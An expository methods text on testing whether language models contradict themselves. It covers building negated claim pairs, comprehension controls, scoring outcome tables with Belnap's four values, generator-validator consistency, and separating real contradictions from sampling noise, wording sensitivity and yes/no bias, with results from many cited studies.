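Putting "not" inside the claim usually gives the most natural sentence, but it may be unclear how much of the claim the "not" applies to. "It is not the case that" applies to everything after it but sounds somewhat stiff. "It is false that" works in much the same way, except that someone who thinks a claim is neither true nor false can reject both the claim and the statement that it is false. This difference rarely matters for plain factual claims.

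Antonyms are the riskiest choice because many leave a middle ground. A bridge can be neither beautiful nor ugly, and "unpopular" is stronger than "not popular". Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, point out that negation involves more than opposites, and that negated sentences often suggest more than they strictly mean. In their example, "John wasn't famous prior to his TV appearance" suggests that the appearance made him famous. Similarly, "The bridge did not open before 1900" suggests that it opened later, so a reader may hesitate to call it true of a bridge that never opened.

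The wording of the question can have a large effect too. Hasan and colleagues asked 29 models 14,320 yes-or-no questions that tested inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". They negated some questions with a prefix ("Is it incorrect that...?") and others with "not" ("Is it not correct that...?"). Accuracy on questions with the same meaning differed by up to 64 percentage points. They note that a question beginning "Is it not..." can sound like a request for agreement, which invites a yes. The gap may be smaller for plain facts than for these inference problems, but the tester can easily avoid the risk by keeping the question fixed and putting the negation inside the claim, as in "Is this statement true: the bridge did not open before 1900?" I would use "not" wherever its scope is clear, "it is not the case that" elsewhere, and antonyms only when the test is about antonyms.

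### Checking the pairs with human readers

Software can insert a "not" into thousands of sentences, but the results need checking. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) used grammatical rules to add "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to existing questions, then filtered the results with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna rejected 21,708 of 126,756 examples, or 17 per cent. One per cent failed on grammar, 5 per cent on ambiguity and 17 per cent on scope, meaning that the negation did not apply cleanly to the whole original claim. Most of the scope failures used "never", which adds a meaning about time.

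People find scope difficult too. When three of the researchers independently judged 240 examples, all three agreed on grammar in more than 99 per cent of cases but on scope in only 77 per cent. Their criteria did not require each pair to be contradictory, since the questions were open. A coherence test needs each pair checked for contradiction as well, which two readers who did not write the pairs can do.

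1. Each reader works alone and sees the claims one at a time, without their partners. The reader writes down what would make each claim true. If the two readers describe different situations, the claim is probably ambiguous.
2. Each reader then sees the two claims together and looks for a situation in which both are true and one in which both are false. Useful cases to try are a mixed group, an empty group, a borderline case, a boundary date and an event that never happened. One convincing example is enough to reject the pair.
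3. The readers check that names, places and dates mean the same thing in both claims.
4. A third person settles disagreements. The tester repairs or drops the faulty pairs, and new readers check the repairs.

Mixing a few deliberately faulty pairs in with the rest will show whether the readers are catching errors. The tester should report how many faulty pairs the readers missed and how many real pairs they rejected.

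### Does the model process the negation?

A pair can pass all these checks and still give misleading results if the model treats "did not open" as "opened". The model will then give the same answer to both questions, which will look like a contradictory position.

In 2020, Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze argued that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, does not teach it negation well enough. They tested models from the generation before today's chatbots, and later researchers found that some of those models did respond to negation when they had enough context. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, suggest that both sides were partly right. They gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the scores for two possible next words. The models gave the right word the higher score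 in 92 to 97 per cent of prompts without a negation but in only 45 to 58 per cent of prompts with one. Adding the negation moved the scores in the right direction in at least 95 per cent of cases, but often not far enough to change which word scored higher.

Yoon and colleagues found a related failure in newer commercial models. Their dataset has 105,048 examples from six benchmarks, two each on facts, logical reasoning and images. They asked each model every question and its negated version separately, then looked at the cases where the model answered the original question correctly. The eight models repeated their original answer under negation in 37.4 to 71.1 per cent of these cases. For example, a model might answer "Madrid" to both "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer in 60.3 per cent of cases and GPT-5.6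 Luna in 48.0 per cent. When models changed their answers, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

Luna also judged whether each answer, including its own, had changed. Human judges agreed with 96 per cent of its decisions, but they checked only answers from Gemma 3-12B, one of Google's open models.

Yoon and colleagues do not report whether any of the models had reasoning enabled, which could make a large difference. Elkins and Chun measured how much a model's apparent support for an action changed across four wordings of a dilemma, on a scale from 0 to 1. Grok 4.1 scored 0.20 with reasoning and 0.47 without it. Although the task was different, this gap is reason enough not to apply Yoon and colleagues' rates to a model that reasons before it answers.

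These rates also don't measure how often models accept both p and not-p. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is an open question with countless correct answers, and a model that replies "Madrid" has neither accepted nor rejected the claim "Madrid is not the capital of Spain". The same model might reject that claim if asked about it directly. The question is also strange, and a model may answer the more ordinary question that it resembles. One of the six benchmarks comes closer to assertion because it uses unfinished sentences, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not". A model that completes this with "association football player" has produced a sentence that contradicts its earlier answer, but it was continuing a sentence, and nobody had asked it whether the finished sentence was true.

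### How the failure happens

Yoon and colleagues examined the internals of four open models, mainly Gemma 3-12B, to find out why models repeat themselves. They traced attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another, and individual neurons, which can make particular words more likely.

When the question about Spain has no "not", some attention heads use the word "Spain" to retrieve "Madrid". When "not" is added, these heads attend less to "Spain", which suppresses "Madrid". Other heads strengthen the information that the answer should be a city. Certain neurons then promote an alternative, such as "Paris". These neurons tend to promote the same few candidates whatever the original answer was, so the model is not reliably identifying which answer to exclude.

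The process can fail because the suppression is too weak to displace the original answer, or because the favoured alternative happens to be the original answer. In Gemma 3-12B, one head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from about 36 to 9 per cent when the model changed its answer, but only from 38 to 17 per cent when it repeated its answer. The researchers then took cases in which the model had repeated its answer and strengthened the changes that negation normally causes. The model now gave the original answer in only 58 per cent of them. This is good evidence that the mechanism affects the answers, at least in the open models. Nobody has shown that Sonnet 5 or Luna works in the same way.

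Models also repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it, though the strength of this pattern varied between models. Yoon and colleagues suggest that negation does not suppress a confident answer enough. Their follow-up did not confirm this, because the attention heads they tested supported the original answer no more in failures than in successes. The cause of the pattern has not been established.

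Zhou and colleagues give a somewhat different account. They found that models represent the negated phrase itself, so that "not gas" promotes "solid", but that attention in later layers then overrides this by promoting words associated with "gas". When they disabled that attention, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64 and 69 per cent. On either account, a model can represent a negation and still answer as if it were absent.

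### Including comprehension controls

A coherence test therefore needs control items that check whether the model can read the negations in the test's questions. The simplest kind supplies the fact. The tester writes "The bridge opened in 1898" and asks whether this makes "The bridge did not open before 1900" false. Another item gives the date as 1905, which makes the same negated claim true. Since the model needs no knowledge of the bridge, a wrong answer suggests trouble understanding the negated sentence or comparing the dates. A matching item without the negation helps distinguish between these two problems.

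Researchers have long used sentences with known truth values in this way. For *This is not a Dataset* (2023), García-Ferrero and colleagues generated a large set of affirmative and negated sentences and found that models judged the affirmative ones well but struggled with the negated ones. Reading tests can also change the negation itself. CondaQA, one of the tests that Tan and Blanco used, groups questions about a passage with questions about edited versions, in which a writer has reworded the negation, changed its scope or removed it. One older model, RoBERTa-large, answered 54 per cent of the questions correctly but got every question right in only 14 per cent of the groups. Scoring whole groups is a stricter check because a model can get single questions right without using the negation.

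The controls should use the same forms of negation as the main test. They should include both familiar and invented facts, since a model that handles "not" correctly in a sentence about an unknown bridge may still get it wrong in a sentence about Madrid. The correct answer should be "yes" for half the controls and "no" for the other half. Hasan and colleagues score each model by the lower of its accuracies on the two halves, so a model can't score well by always answering "yes".

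Even a modest rate of misreading can distort the main result. Suppose a model misreads the negated claim in 10 per cent of 500 contradictory pairs and is otherwise consistent. It will give the same answer to both questions in those 50 pairs, although it holds no contradictory position on any of them.

For each conflicting pair, the tester can check whether the model interprets the negated sentence correctly. If a model accepts both "The bridge opened before 1900" and "The bridge did not open before 1900", the tester can ask in a new conversation whether the negated claim would be true of a bridge that opened in 1898. If the model answers yes, the tester should record a probable misreading and not count the pair as a contradictory position. If it answers no, a misreading is less likely, though the model may still have misread the sentence the first time. The tester should report the misreadings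 separately, because a user who asked both questions would still have received two answers that cannot both be right.

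## Putting both questions to the model and scoring the answers

Once a pair of claims has passed its checks, the tester puts each claim to the model in a separate new conversation. In the first, the tester might ask, "Is this statement true: the bridge opened before 1900? Answer yes, no or uncertain." In the second, the tester asks the same question about "The bridge did not open before 1900". The model version, system prompt, reasoning setting and order of the answer options must be the same both times, and any feature that carries memories between conversations must be off. After the coders have coded the answers, the tester compares the two codes for each pair.

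### The outcome table

Each question has three possible answers, so there are nine combinations. The table groups them by outcome, with p standing for the first claim. A weak rejection goes in the rows for withholding.

| Answer to p | Answer to not-p | Outcome | Belnap's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Split verdict for p | True |
| No | Yes | Split verdict for not-p | False |
| Yes | Yes | Double acceptance | Both |
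| No | No | Double rejection | Neither |
| Yes | Withholds | Withheld answer | True |
| Withholds | Yes | Withheld answer | False |
| No (to either claim) | Withholds on the other | Withheld answer | Neither |
| Withholds | Withholds | Withheld answer | Neither |

The values in the last column come from the logician Nuel Belnap, who in 1977 described how a computer should reason when its information is incomplete or contradictory. For each claim, the computer records separately whether it has been told that the claim is true and whether it has been told that the claim is false. The four possible combinations are the values of FDE, the weakest of the logics compared earlier. To apply them to a language model, the tester treats a yes to p as a report that p is true and a yes to not-p as a report that p is false. A value of "both" then means that the model answered yes to both questions, and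 doesn't imply that the claim about the bridge is both true and false.

*A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026) describes this system, in which negation swaps "true" and "false" but leaves "both" and "neither" unchanged. The number of double acceptances therefore doesn't depend on which claim in a pair the tester calls p. The values can be ordered by truth, from "false" up to "true", or by information, from "neither" up to "both". Because "both" ranks highest for information, a model can give more information without becoming more useful.

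Belnap's values are too coarse to replace the outcome table, because "neither" covers both a model that withholds judgment on both p and not-p and a model that denies both. Under classical rules, only the model that denies both has an incoherent position. A tester could instead treat a no to p as a report that p is false and a no to not-p as a report that p is true, but then denying both would get the value "both", the same as accepting both, so it is safer to keep the original answers.

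*Neither True nor False* (2026) tested small open models on plural sentences that may be neither true nor false, such as "The bridges are stone" and "The bridges are not stone" when a town has one stone bridge and one steel one. With one of the prompts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct accepted neither sentence of a pair in 92 per cent of cases, but that figure combines three patterns of answers. The model answered "false" to both sentences in 54 per cent of all cases, "neither" to both in 2 per cent, and "false" to one and "neither" to the other in 36 per cent. A test that offered only "true" and "false" could not have distinguished these patterns.

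### Scoring 100 pairs

Suppose a tester puts 100 contradictory pairs to a model and gets these results.

| Outcome | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Share of answered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only p | 40 | 40% | 47.1% |
| Accepts only not-p | 22 | 22% | 25.9% |
| Accepts both | 14 | 14% | 16.5% |
| Rejects both | 9 | 9% | 10.6% |
| At least one answer withheld | 15 | 15% | – |

The model gave a full verdict on both claims in 85 of the 100 pairs, so coverage is 85 per cent. Double acceptance occurred in 14 pairs, which is 14 per cent of all pairs and 16.5 per cent of the answered ones. A user can expect this conflict at the first rate on similar questions. The second rate excludes the 15 pairs in which the model withheld at least one verdict. If the model had answered those fully, the rate for all 100 pairs could have been anywhere from 14 to 29 per cent.

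The contradiction rate, which counts both double acceptances and double rejections, is 23 out of 85, or 27.1 per cent. Testers should report the two separately, because double rejection is weaker evidence of incoherence. They should also give a margin of error, because with only 85 answered pairs, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the double acceptance rate runs from about 10 to 26 per cent.

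A rate of 16.5 per cent means little until the tester knows what unrelated answers would have produced. In the answered pairs, the model said yes to p 54 times (40 + 14) and yes to not-p 36 times (22 + 14). If the two answers had been independent, the expected number of double acceptances would have been:

54 × 36 / 85 = 22.9

The same calculation for the noes gives 31 × 49 / 85 = 17.9 double rejections. Independent answers would have produced about 41 conflicts in total, but the model produced 23. Its answer to one question therefore helps predict its answer to the other, though far from perfectly. Cohen's kappa, used earlier to compare coders, is 0.44 here.

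A low rate of accepting both claims can be misleading, so it should be compared with a chance baseline. A model that says yes at random to one question in ten will accept both claims in only 1 per cent of pairs, but it will reject both in 81 per cent. The totals can also make some conflicts unavoidable. In the example, the model said yes 90 times across 85 pairs, so it must have accepted both claims in at least five of them. The number of double acceptances minus the number of double rejections always equals the number of yeses minus the number of answered pairs (here, 14 − 9 = 90 − 85). An excess of one over the other therefore shows only that the model leans towards yes or no, and distinguishing such a leaning from a stable contradiction requires repeated sampling and rewording.

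### Asking the model to verify and to refute

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, ran a version of this test that needs no negated sentences. They wanted to use a language model as the source of information for a Belnap-style computer. They gave the model a question and a proposed answer in two separate prompts, one asking whether the answer was correct and the other whether it could be refuted. The model had to end its first reply with "verified" or "cannot verify" and its second with "refuted" or "cannot refute". The researchers sampled three replies to each prompt and took the majority verdict.

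Both prompts concern the same claim, so the model cannot err by misreading the scope of a "not". The wording also distinguishes denial from weak rejection. A model that can neither verify nor refute an answer has withheld judgment, while one that does both has asserted and denied the same claim.

The test used 400 items from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 400 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual ones. Half of the proposed answers were right. Three large models and three smaller ones verified and refuted the same answer on about 30 per cent of the items in each set.

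The rates behind that average depended strongly on the prompt. Allen and colleagues used a short prompt, a long one that gave instructions for step-by-step reasoning, and a third that added worked examples. Averaged over the six models and two sets, the rate of "both" was about 10 per cent with the short prompt, 46 per cent with the long one and 36 per cent with the examples. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's rate rose from 5.8 to 56 per cent when the long prompt replaced the short one. Across all combinations of model, set and prompt, the rate ranged from 3.5 to 62 per cent.

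The long prompts probably caused many of these conflicts. The refutation prompt includes the instruction "Focus on building an affirmative case for why the answer is incorrect", and the verification prompt tells the model that its goal is not to find fault. Someone who follows both instructions will argue for each side in turn. The long prompts also introduced the step-by-step reasoning, so the study cannot separate its effect from that of the one-sided instructions. A coherence test should use neutral wording to ask for a verdict and keep the two prompts as alike as possible.

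Allen and colleagues then kept only the items on which the model had given a split verdict, and checked those verdicts against the right answers. They used macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to right and wrong proposed answers and has a maximum of 1. On GPQA, the large models scored 0.699 on the items kept, against 0.633 when a single prompt asked whether each answer was true or false. On SimpleQA, the figures were 0.736 and 0.657. The higher accuracy on the kept items suggests that conflicts tend to occur where a model is unreliable. But the two scores cover different items, because the single-prompt score includes all 400. Allen and colleagues did not test whether discarding the same number of items by a simpler method, such as dropping those with low confidence, would have helped as much.

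But coverage fell to 0.589 on GPQA. Allen and colleagues count only split verdicts as covered, so a contradiction lowers their figure just as withholding does. Coverage in the example above was 89 per cent because that definition excluded only the 11 per cent of items that the large models neither verified nor refuted. It would be 62 per cent under Allen and colleagues' definition. Coverage figures are comparable only if the testers treated contradictions in the same way.

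Newer models have since replaced all six. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, asking separately about a correct value and an altered one. The two values are contraries, so only accepting both counts as a conflict. GPT-5.4 accepted 82 per cent of the correct values and failed to reject 36 per cent of the altered ones. If each failure to reject was an acceptance, it must have accepted both values for at least 18 per cent of the facts, because 82 and 36 add up to 118. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figures were 82 and 17 per cent, which add up to less than 100, so it may not have accepted both values for any fact. These facts are obscure, and conflicts would probably be rarer for well-known ones.

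The same study illustrates why a tester must count pairs of answers. Suppose that Alice and Bob disagree about the score of a 2013 basketball game, and Alice is right. Davidson and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 would accept only Alice's score 70 per cent of the time, only Bob's 2.4 per cent, both 10 per cent and neither 17.6 per cent. These figures come from multiplying the separate rates, 80 per cent for accepting a correct score and 88 per cent for rejecting an altered one, so they are the rates expected if the two judgements were independent. The real rate of double acceptance could be anything from 0 to 12 per cent, depending on how often the model's two kinds of mistake fall on the same games.

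### How withholding can buy consistency

Since a model can avoid every conflict by withholding, a developer who rewards it for avoiding contradictions and doesn't penalise it for withholding should expect it to withhold more. Mohammad and Hasan built *Coherence Under Commitment* around the problem. On each of 204 items from FOLIO, a set of logic exercises, they added the model's rescaled scores for yes when asked whether a conclusion followed and whether its negation did:

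c = p(claim) + p(negation)

They call c the commitment score and count any excess over 1 as a violation. They record a verdict when one of the two scores is at least 0.60 and exceeds the other by at least 0.10. Coverage is the share of items with a verdict.

Qwen2.5-3B had the smallest average violation (0.025) but a coverage of only 7.4 per cent. TinyLlama-1.1B had a coverage of 79.4 per cent but a violation on every item. A ranking by violations alone would put Qwen first. The warning against such a ranking is sound, but the evidence comes only from small models, of up to eight billion parameters. Also, c does not measure decisiveness, as four idealised models show.

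| Model's answers | Score for p | Score for not-p | Sum (c) | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts p, rejects not-p | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Accepts both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Rejects both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Undecided on both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The sum measures how readily a model answers yes, not how decisive it is. A perfectly decisive, coherent model gets the same sum as one evenly split between yes and no. Accepting both claims gives the highest "commitment" and rejecting both gives the lowest, although each involves two firm answers. Mohammad and Hasan concede part of this, noting that the sum alone ranks TinyLlama first. The average distance of the two scores from 0.5 could measure decisiveness instead. It is greatest for the first three models in the table and zero for the fourth.

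A higher sum isn't always better, either. In 62 of the 204 items, the premises leave the matter open, so the right answer to both questions is no and c should be 0. In the other 142, c should be 1. A perfect model would therefore average 0.70 and have a coverage of 70 per cent, which is lower than TinyLlama's coverage. Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 0.67, close to the ideal, but classified only 40 per cent of the items correctly.

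Mohammad and Hasan's coverage figure is also flawed because it includes many cases in which the model accepts both the claim and its negation, all of which Allen and colleagues exclude. If a model gives the claim 0.95 and the negation 0.80, the rule records a verdict of "true", even though the model would answer yes to both questions. Coverage depends on the thresholds too, even for the same model. When they raised the required score from 0.60 to 0.80 and the required margin from 0.10 to 0.20, Phi-2's coverage fell from 41.7 to 13.7 per cent, while its accuracy on the remaining items rose from 56.5 to 75 per cent.

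The tester should report the contradiction rate next to coverage, using counts from the outcome table. When two models differ in coverage, the tester should also compare them on the pairs both answered, since the model that answered fewer may have skipped the hardest ones. Including a few pairs that nobody could settle, such as one about an unrecorded private conversation, helps show whether a model withholds answers when it should or just withholds them often.

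### Having the model judge its own answer

A second procedure starts from an open question. The tester asks when the bridge opened, the model replies "1898", and in a new conversation the tester asks whether the bridge opened in 1898. If the model says no, it has asserted and denied the same claim, which is a conflict in all four logics. A weak rejection is also worth recording. Because the claim comes from the model's own answer, the tester doesn't need a negated sentence or a list of claims prepared in advance.

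The usual name for such tests, generator-validator consistency, comes from *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023). The generator is the model answering the question, and the validator is the same model judging the answer. The paper opens with an example from September 2023, in which ChatGPT gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8, then answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15.

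A model that calls every answer correct would get a perfect score on the simplest version of this test. Li and colleagues prevented this in two ways. For some tasks, they asked the model for a right answer and a wrong one and checked whether it later told them apart. For others, they showed the model two options in random order. A model that always gives the same verdict then scores 50 per cent, the chance baseline.

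GPT-4 was consistent 75.8 per cent of the time on average. It scored 95.3 per cent on general knowledge but only 62 per cent on a task that involved changing one number in an equation to reach a given total. Some of these failures may not be contradictions. If a model tries to write an incorrect sum, accidentally writes a correct one and later calls it correct, the test marks it as inconsistent, although its only mistake was in writing the sum. For factual questions, it is simpler to have the model judge its own answer and a plausible rival in separate conversations. A model that accepts 90 per cent of its own answers and 85 per cent of the rivals is mostly saying yes whichever answer it is shown.

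Guessing can also make answers seem to conflict when they follow from the same estimates. Suppose a model assigns a 40 per cent probability to a bridge having opened in 1898, 35 per cent to 1899 and 25 per cent to 1901. Its best answer to "When did the bridge open?" is 1898, but its best answer to "Did the bridge open in 1898?" is no, because there is a 60 per cent probability that it opened in another year. The tester should therefore let the model answer "uncertain" to both questions and not code a forced guess as an assertion.

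Many later studies measure how accurately models judge answers rather than whether the models are coherent. *LUMOS* (2026) sorts judgements into four groups, according to whether the proposed answer is right and whether the model calls it right. If the answers are the model's own, scoring for accuracy gives the model credit for rejecting its mistake, even though it has then asserted and denied the same claim, and withholds credit if it coherently stands by the mistake. The *LUMOS* prompt also includes the reasoning behind the answer, which a coherence test should leave out because it could influence the verdict.

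Better judgement can even produce more conflicts. *UQ* (2025) found that accuracy at checking answers to hard questions rose faster than accuracy at producing them from OpenAI's o3-mini to o3. On the basketball scores, GPT-5.4 produced the right score about half the time, and it rejected 20 per cent of correct scores and 88 per cent of altered ones. If it rejected its own wrong scores as often as altered ones, it would reject 54 per cent of its own answers (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.88). The actual figure is probably lower, because a model is likely to find its own mistakes plausible. Even so, a model that often rejects its own answers to hard questions may be poor at producing answers but good at checking them.

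Davidson and colleagues also found a conflict that this procedure detects only if the tester asks about rival answers. They trained eight open models on invented facts, then trained them further on sentences in which a new answer replaced the old one. The models gave the new answer when asked an open question, but when asked to judge proposed answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models showed a milder form of this conflict with weekly music charts. They were less likely to reject a song that had held the same position in a neighbouring week than a random song from the top ten. Superseded answers, such as a previous mayor or an old record, therefore make a demanding test, provided that the question states the date.

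A model can refuse far more often in one step than in the other. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, refused most of the open questions on the less widely reported subjects, but none of the GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 models refused to judge a proposed answer. The tester should report how often the model answered the open question, because the later judgements cover only those cases.

When a question has several right answers, a model can accept an answer it rarely gives without contradicting itself. Asked for an example of a noble gas, it may nearly always say helium and almost never oganesson, yet it should accept both when asked to judge them. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, use this example to explain why the probability of giving an answer need not match the probability of accepting it. A tester working with written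 replies rather than probabilities can simply count how often the model rejects an answer it gave.

A tester who compares probabilities needs to correct for how common each word is in general. Rodriguez and colleagues derive a correction for an idealised rational agent, which divides the probability of an answer when the agent is asked for a right one by its probability when the agent is asked for a wrong one. Suppose the agent answers "helium" with a probability of 60 per cent when asked for a right answer and 0.6 per cent when asked for a wrong one, and that the figures for "oganesson" are 0.2 and 0.002 per cent. Both ratios are 100, so the agent should accept either answer with a probability of about 99 per cent. The calculation assumes that a word's general frequency affects both probabilities equally. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that language models are not idealised rational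 agents, and that developers rarely train them to give wrong answers on request. The corrected score is therefore safer for ranking a model's answers than for deciding that the model has contradicted itself.

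## Separating a contradiction from unstable or biased answers

In the example with 100 pairs, each of the 14 double acceptances is based on a single answer to each question. A model may accept both "The bridge opened before 1900" and "The bridge did not open before 1900" because it reliably gives those two answers, or because it has no settled answer and happened to produce two yeses. Apart from misread negations, which the comprehension controls address, a double acceptance has five possible explanations other than a real contradiction, and each needs its own control.

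| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | Ask each question at least ten times, each time in a new conversation. |
| Sensitivity to wording | Ask about the same claim in several checked rewordings. |
| A tendency to say yes | Also ask "Is this statement false?", so that accepting the claim takes a "no". |
| A preference for the first or last option | Reverse the order of the options in half the samples and report the halves separately. |
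| Errors in reading the replies | Have a person read the replies behind every apparent conflict. |

A conflict that persists across repeated samples, rewordings and answer formats is a stable contradiction.

### Ten answers to each question

Suppose a tester has three contradictory pairs, about a bridge, a station and a museum. The tester asks each question ten times, and the model always answers yes or no. Because the conversations are separate, the chance that two randomly drawn answers, one to each question in a pair, are both yes (a double acceptance) is the product of the two questions' yes rates.

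| Pair | Yes to p | Yes to not-p | Accepts both | Rejects both | Split verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Station | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Museum | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9% | 9% | 82% |

Only the answers about the bridge show a stable contradiction, and it still has to persist when the questions are reworded and the other controls are applied. The model has no settled answer about the station. Its position on the museum is mostly coherent, with an occasional slip.

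In a test that asks each question once, the slips can outnumber the real contradictions. If 5 of 100 pairs are like the bridge, 15 like the station and 80 like the museum, the tester should expect about 16 double acceptances (5 + 3.75 + 7.2). More than two-thirds of them would come from pairs without a stable contradiction. The chance baseline calculated from the yes rates describes the test as a whole, so it can't be used to identify those pairs.

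Ten answers give only a rough estimate. Five yeses out of ten are compatible with a true yes rate anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent, and ten out of ten with a rate as low as 69 per cent (95 per cent confidence intervals). Ten is a practical minimum, and Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues also used ten in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*. Many questions will get the same answer every time. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), 82.7 per cent of model-question pairs produced the same answer in all 33 samples.

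Testers often reduce repeated answers to a majority vote, which discards most of this information. Six yeses out of ten to each question would count as a double acceptance, just like the bridge's ten out of ten. The museum pair would count as coherent, although a user who asked both questions once would get conflicting answers 18 per cent of the time. For the station, the result would depend on the rule for breaking ties. An odd number of samples avoids ties, but if a model says yes half the time, the majority will still be yes half the time, whether the tester takes three samples or 33.

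### Why temperature zero is not enough

Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each piece of text. At zero, the program always picks the most probable piece, so in principle the same prompt always gets the same answer, and ten repetitions amount to one observation. Setting the temperature to zero removes sampling noise, but it also hides how close the decision was. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 for both p and not-p. At the ordinary setting of 1, a single answer to each question gives a double acceptance 26 per cent of the time. At zero it happens every time, and the counts are 10 and 10, as for the bridge, even though a small change in wording could tip either answer to "no".

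In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much a question's wording affects models' answers once sampling noise is removed. They put paraphrased questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks to 13 models, always taking the most probable output. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks removed near-copies and versions that seemed to change the meaning. People who checked about 1,250 of the surviving pairs judged that 92 to 98 per cent asked exactly the same thing, depending on the benchmark.

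Rewording the questions barely changed overall accuracy. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 got 38.3 per cent of the original questions right, and 38.4 per cent when a majority vote across the wordings decided each grade. But the vote changed the grade on 13.9 per cent of the questions, with gains and losses nearly cancelling out, and 29.7 per cent of all questions received at least two different grades across their wordings. The highest values of these two measures for any model and benchmark were 23.3 and 47.6 per cent, both from Qwen-3 0.6B, the smallest model tested. Larger Qwen models and models that reasoned before answering were more consistent, but still not fully consistent.

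These figures are not contradiction rates. Answers to factual questions were graded "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", so a model that answered one wording and declined another counted as inconsistent without having contradicted itself. A model that gave two different wrong answers counted as consistent, because both received the same grade. Paraphrases can also change a question's meaning. If a question has five paraphrases and each has a 5 per cent chance of changing the meaning, 23 per cent of questions will have at least one faulty version. Faghih and colleagues report that a stricter check with several judges left their conclusions unchanged. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

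A tester can also keep the question the same and change the text around it. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put a related but irrelevant sentence before each question. For example, they began an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace with "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend." They collected 30 answers with such additions and 30 without, then scored the similarity of the two sets from 0 to 1.

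Averaged over 16 models, this score separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement among repeated samples did. On a set of arithmetic problems, a right answer scored higher than a wrong one 91.7 per cent of the time, against 86.1 per cent for repeated sampling and 84.1 per cent for paraphrasing. On SimpleQA, the figures were 82.3, 79.2 and 77.3 per cent. The advantage was smaller on high-school statistics (59.7 against 57.7 per cent for repeated sampling), where every method was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

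Changing the context therefore reveals some instability that repetition misses. But the score can't replace the counts, because it only compares the answers with and without the added sentence and ignores how mixed they already were. The score would be nearly perfect if the model still said yes to the station questions half the time after the addition. It would also be nearly perfect for a model that always accepts both claims about the bridge.

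### Leaning towards an answer or a position

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever the question proposes. If language models did the same, they would often accept both a claim and its negation, but their biases vary. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models about legal texts, sometimes as a neutral choice ("Valid" or "Void") and sometimes as a yes-or-no question. In English, the yes-or-no format pushed the models towards disagreeing. They answered "no" 31 to 203 per cent more often, depending on the model, than they chose the equivalent option in the neutral format.

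Braun's counts suggest that the models more likely lean towards rejecting the claim, or prefer the first option in the neutral format. He concludes instead that they lean towards the word "no" whatever it means, even in answer to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where "no" accepts the claim. GPT-4o chose the first option, which also accepts the claim, 2,129 times in the neutral format, so if it were consistent, it would have answered no to the "disagree" question as many times. It did so 1,476 times, and the other four models also said no less often than they had chosen the first option. Braun had compared the noes with the number of times each model chose the second option, which rejects the claim. A lean towards rejection would produce double rejections.

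Reversing the question shows whether a model is responding to the claim or to the form of the question. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) reversed the question for 16 models that judged whether actions were wise. Five models said yes to "wise" 19 to 36 per cent of the time and yes to "unwise" or "a mistake" 75 to 90 per cent of the time, which is coherent. Four others changed their verdict under all three reversed wordings. The reversed questions also gave noisier results. Asking "Is this statement false?" about a negated claim creates a double negative, so the comprehension controls should include that wording.

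Reversing a question may not reveal a bias. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked ten recent models whether they approved of or opposed courses of action in 20 moral dilemmas. He varied the question, the order of the options and the answer labels independently, so that he could separate a bias towards a word from a bias towards a position among the options. Using neutral labels such as A and B, he could also measure a bias towards the affirmative verdict itself. He scored each bias from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and either extreme means that the bias decides every answer.

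Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the last option, but no clear pull towards either verdict. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed almost no bias in the yes-or-no format, but had a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict when the labels were A and B. Perhaps a bias against the word "yes" cancelled out that pull in the yes-or-no format. The questions were dilemmas on which a model may have no firm view, so the biases could be smaller for plain facts. Still, testing with more than one set of answer labels is worth the small extra effort.

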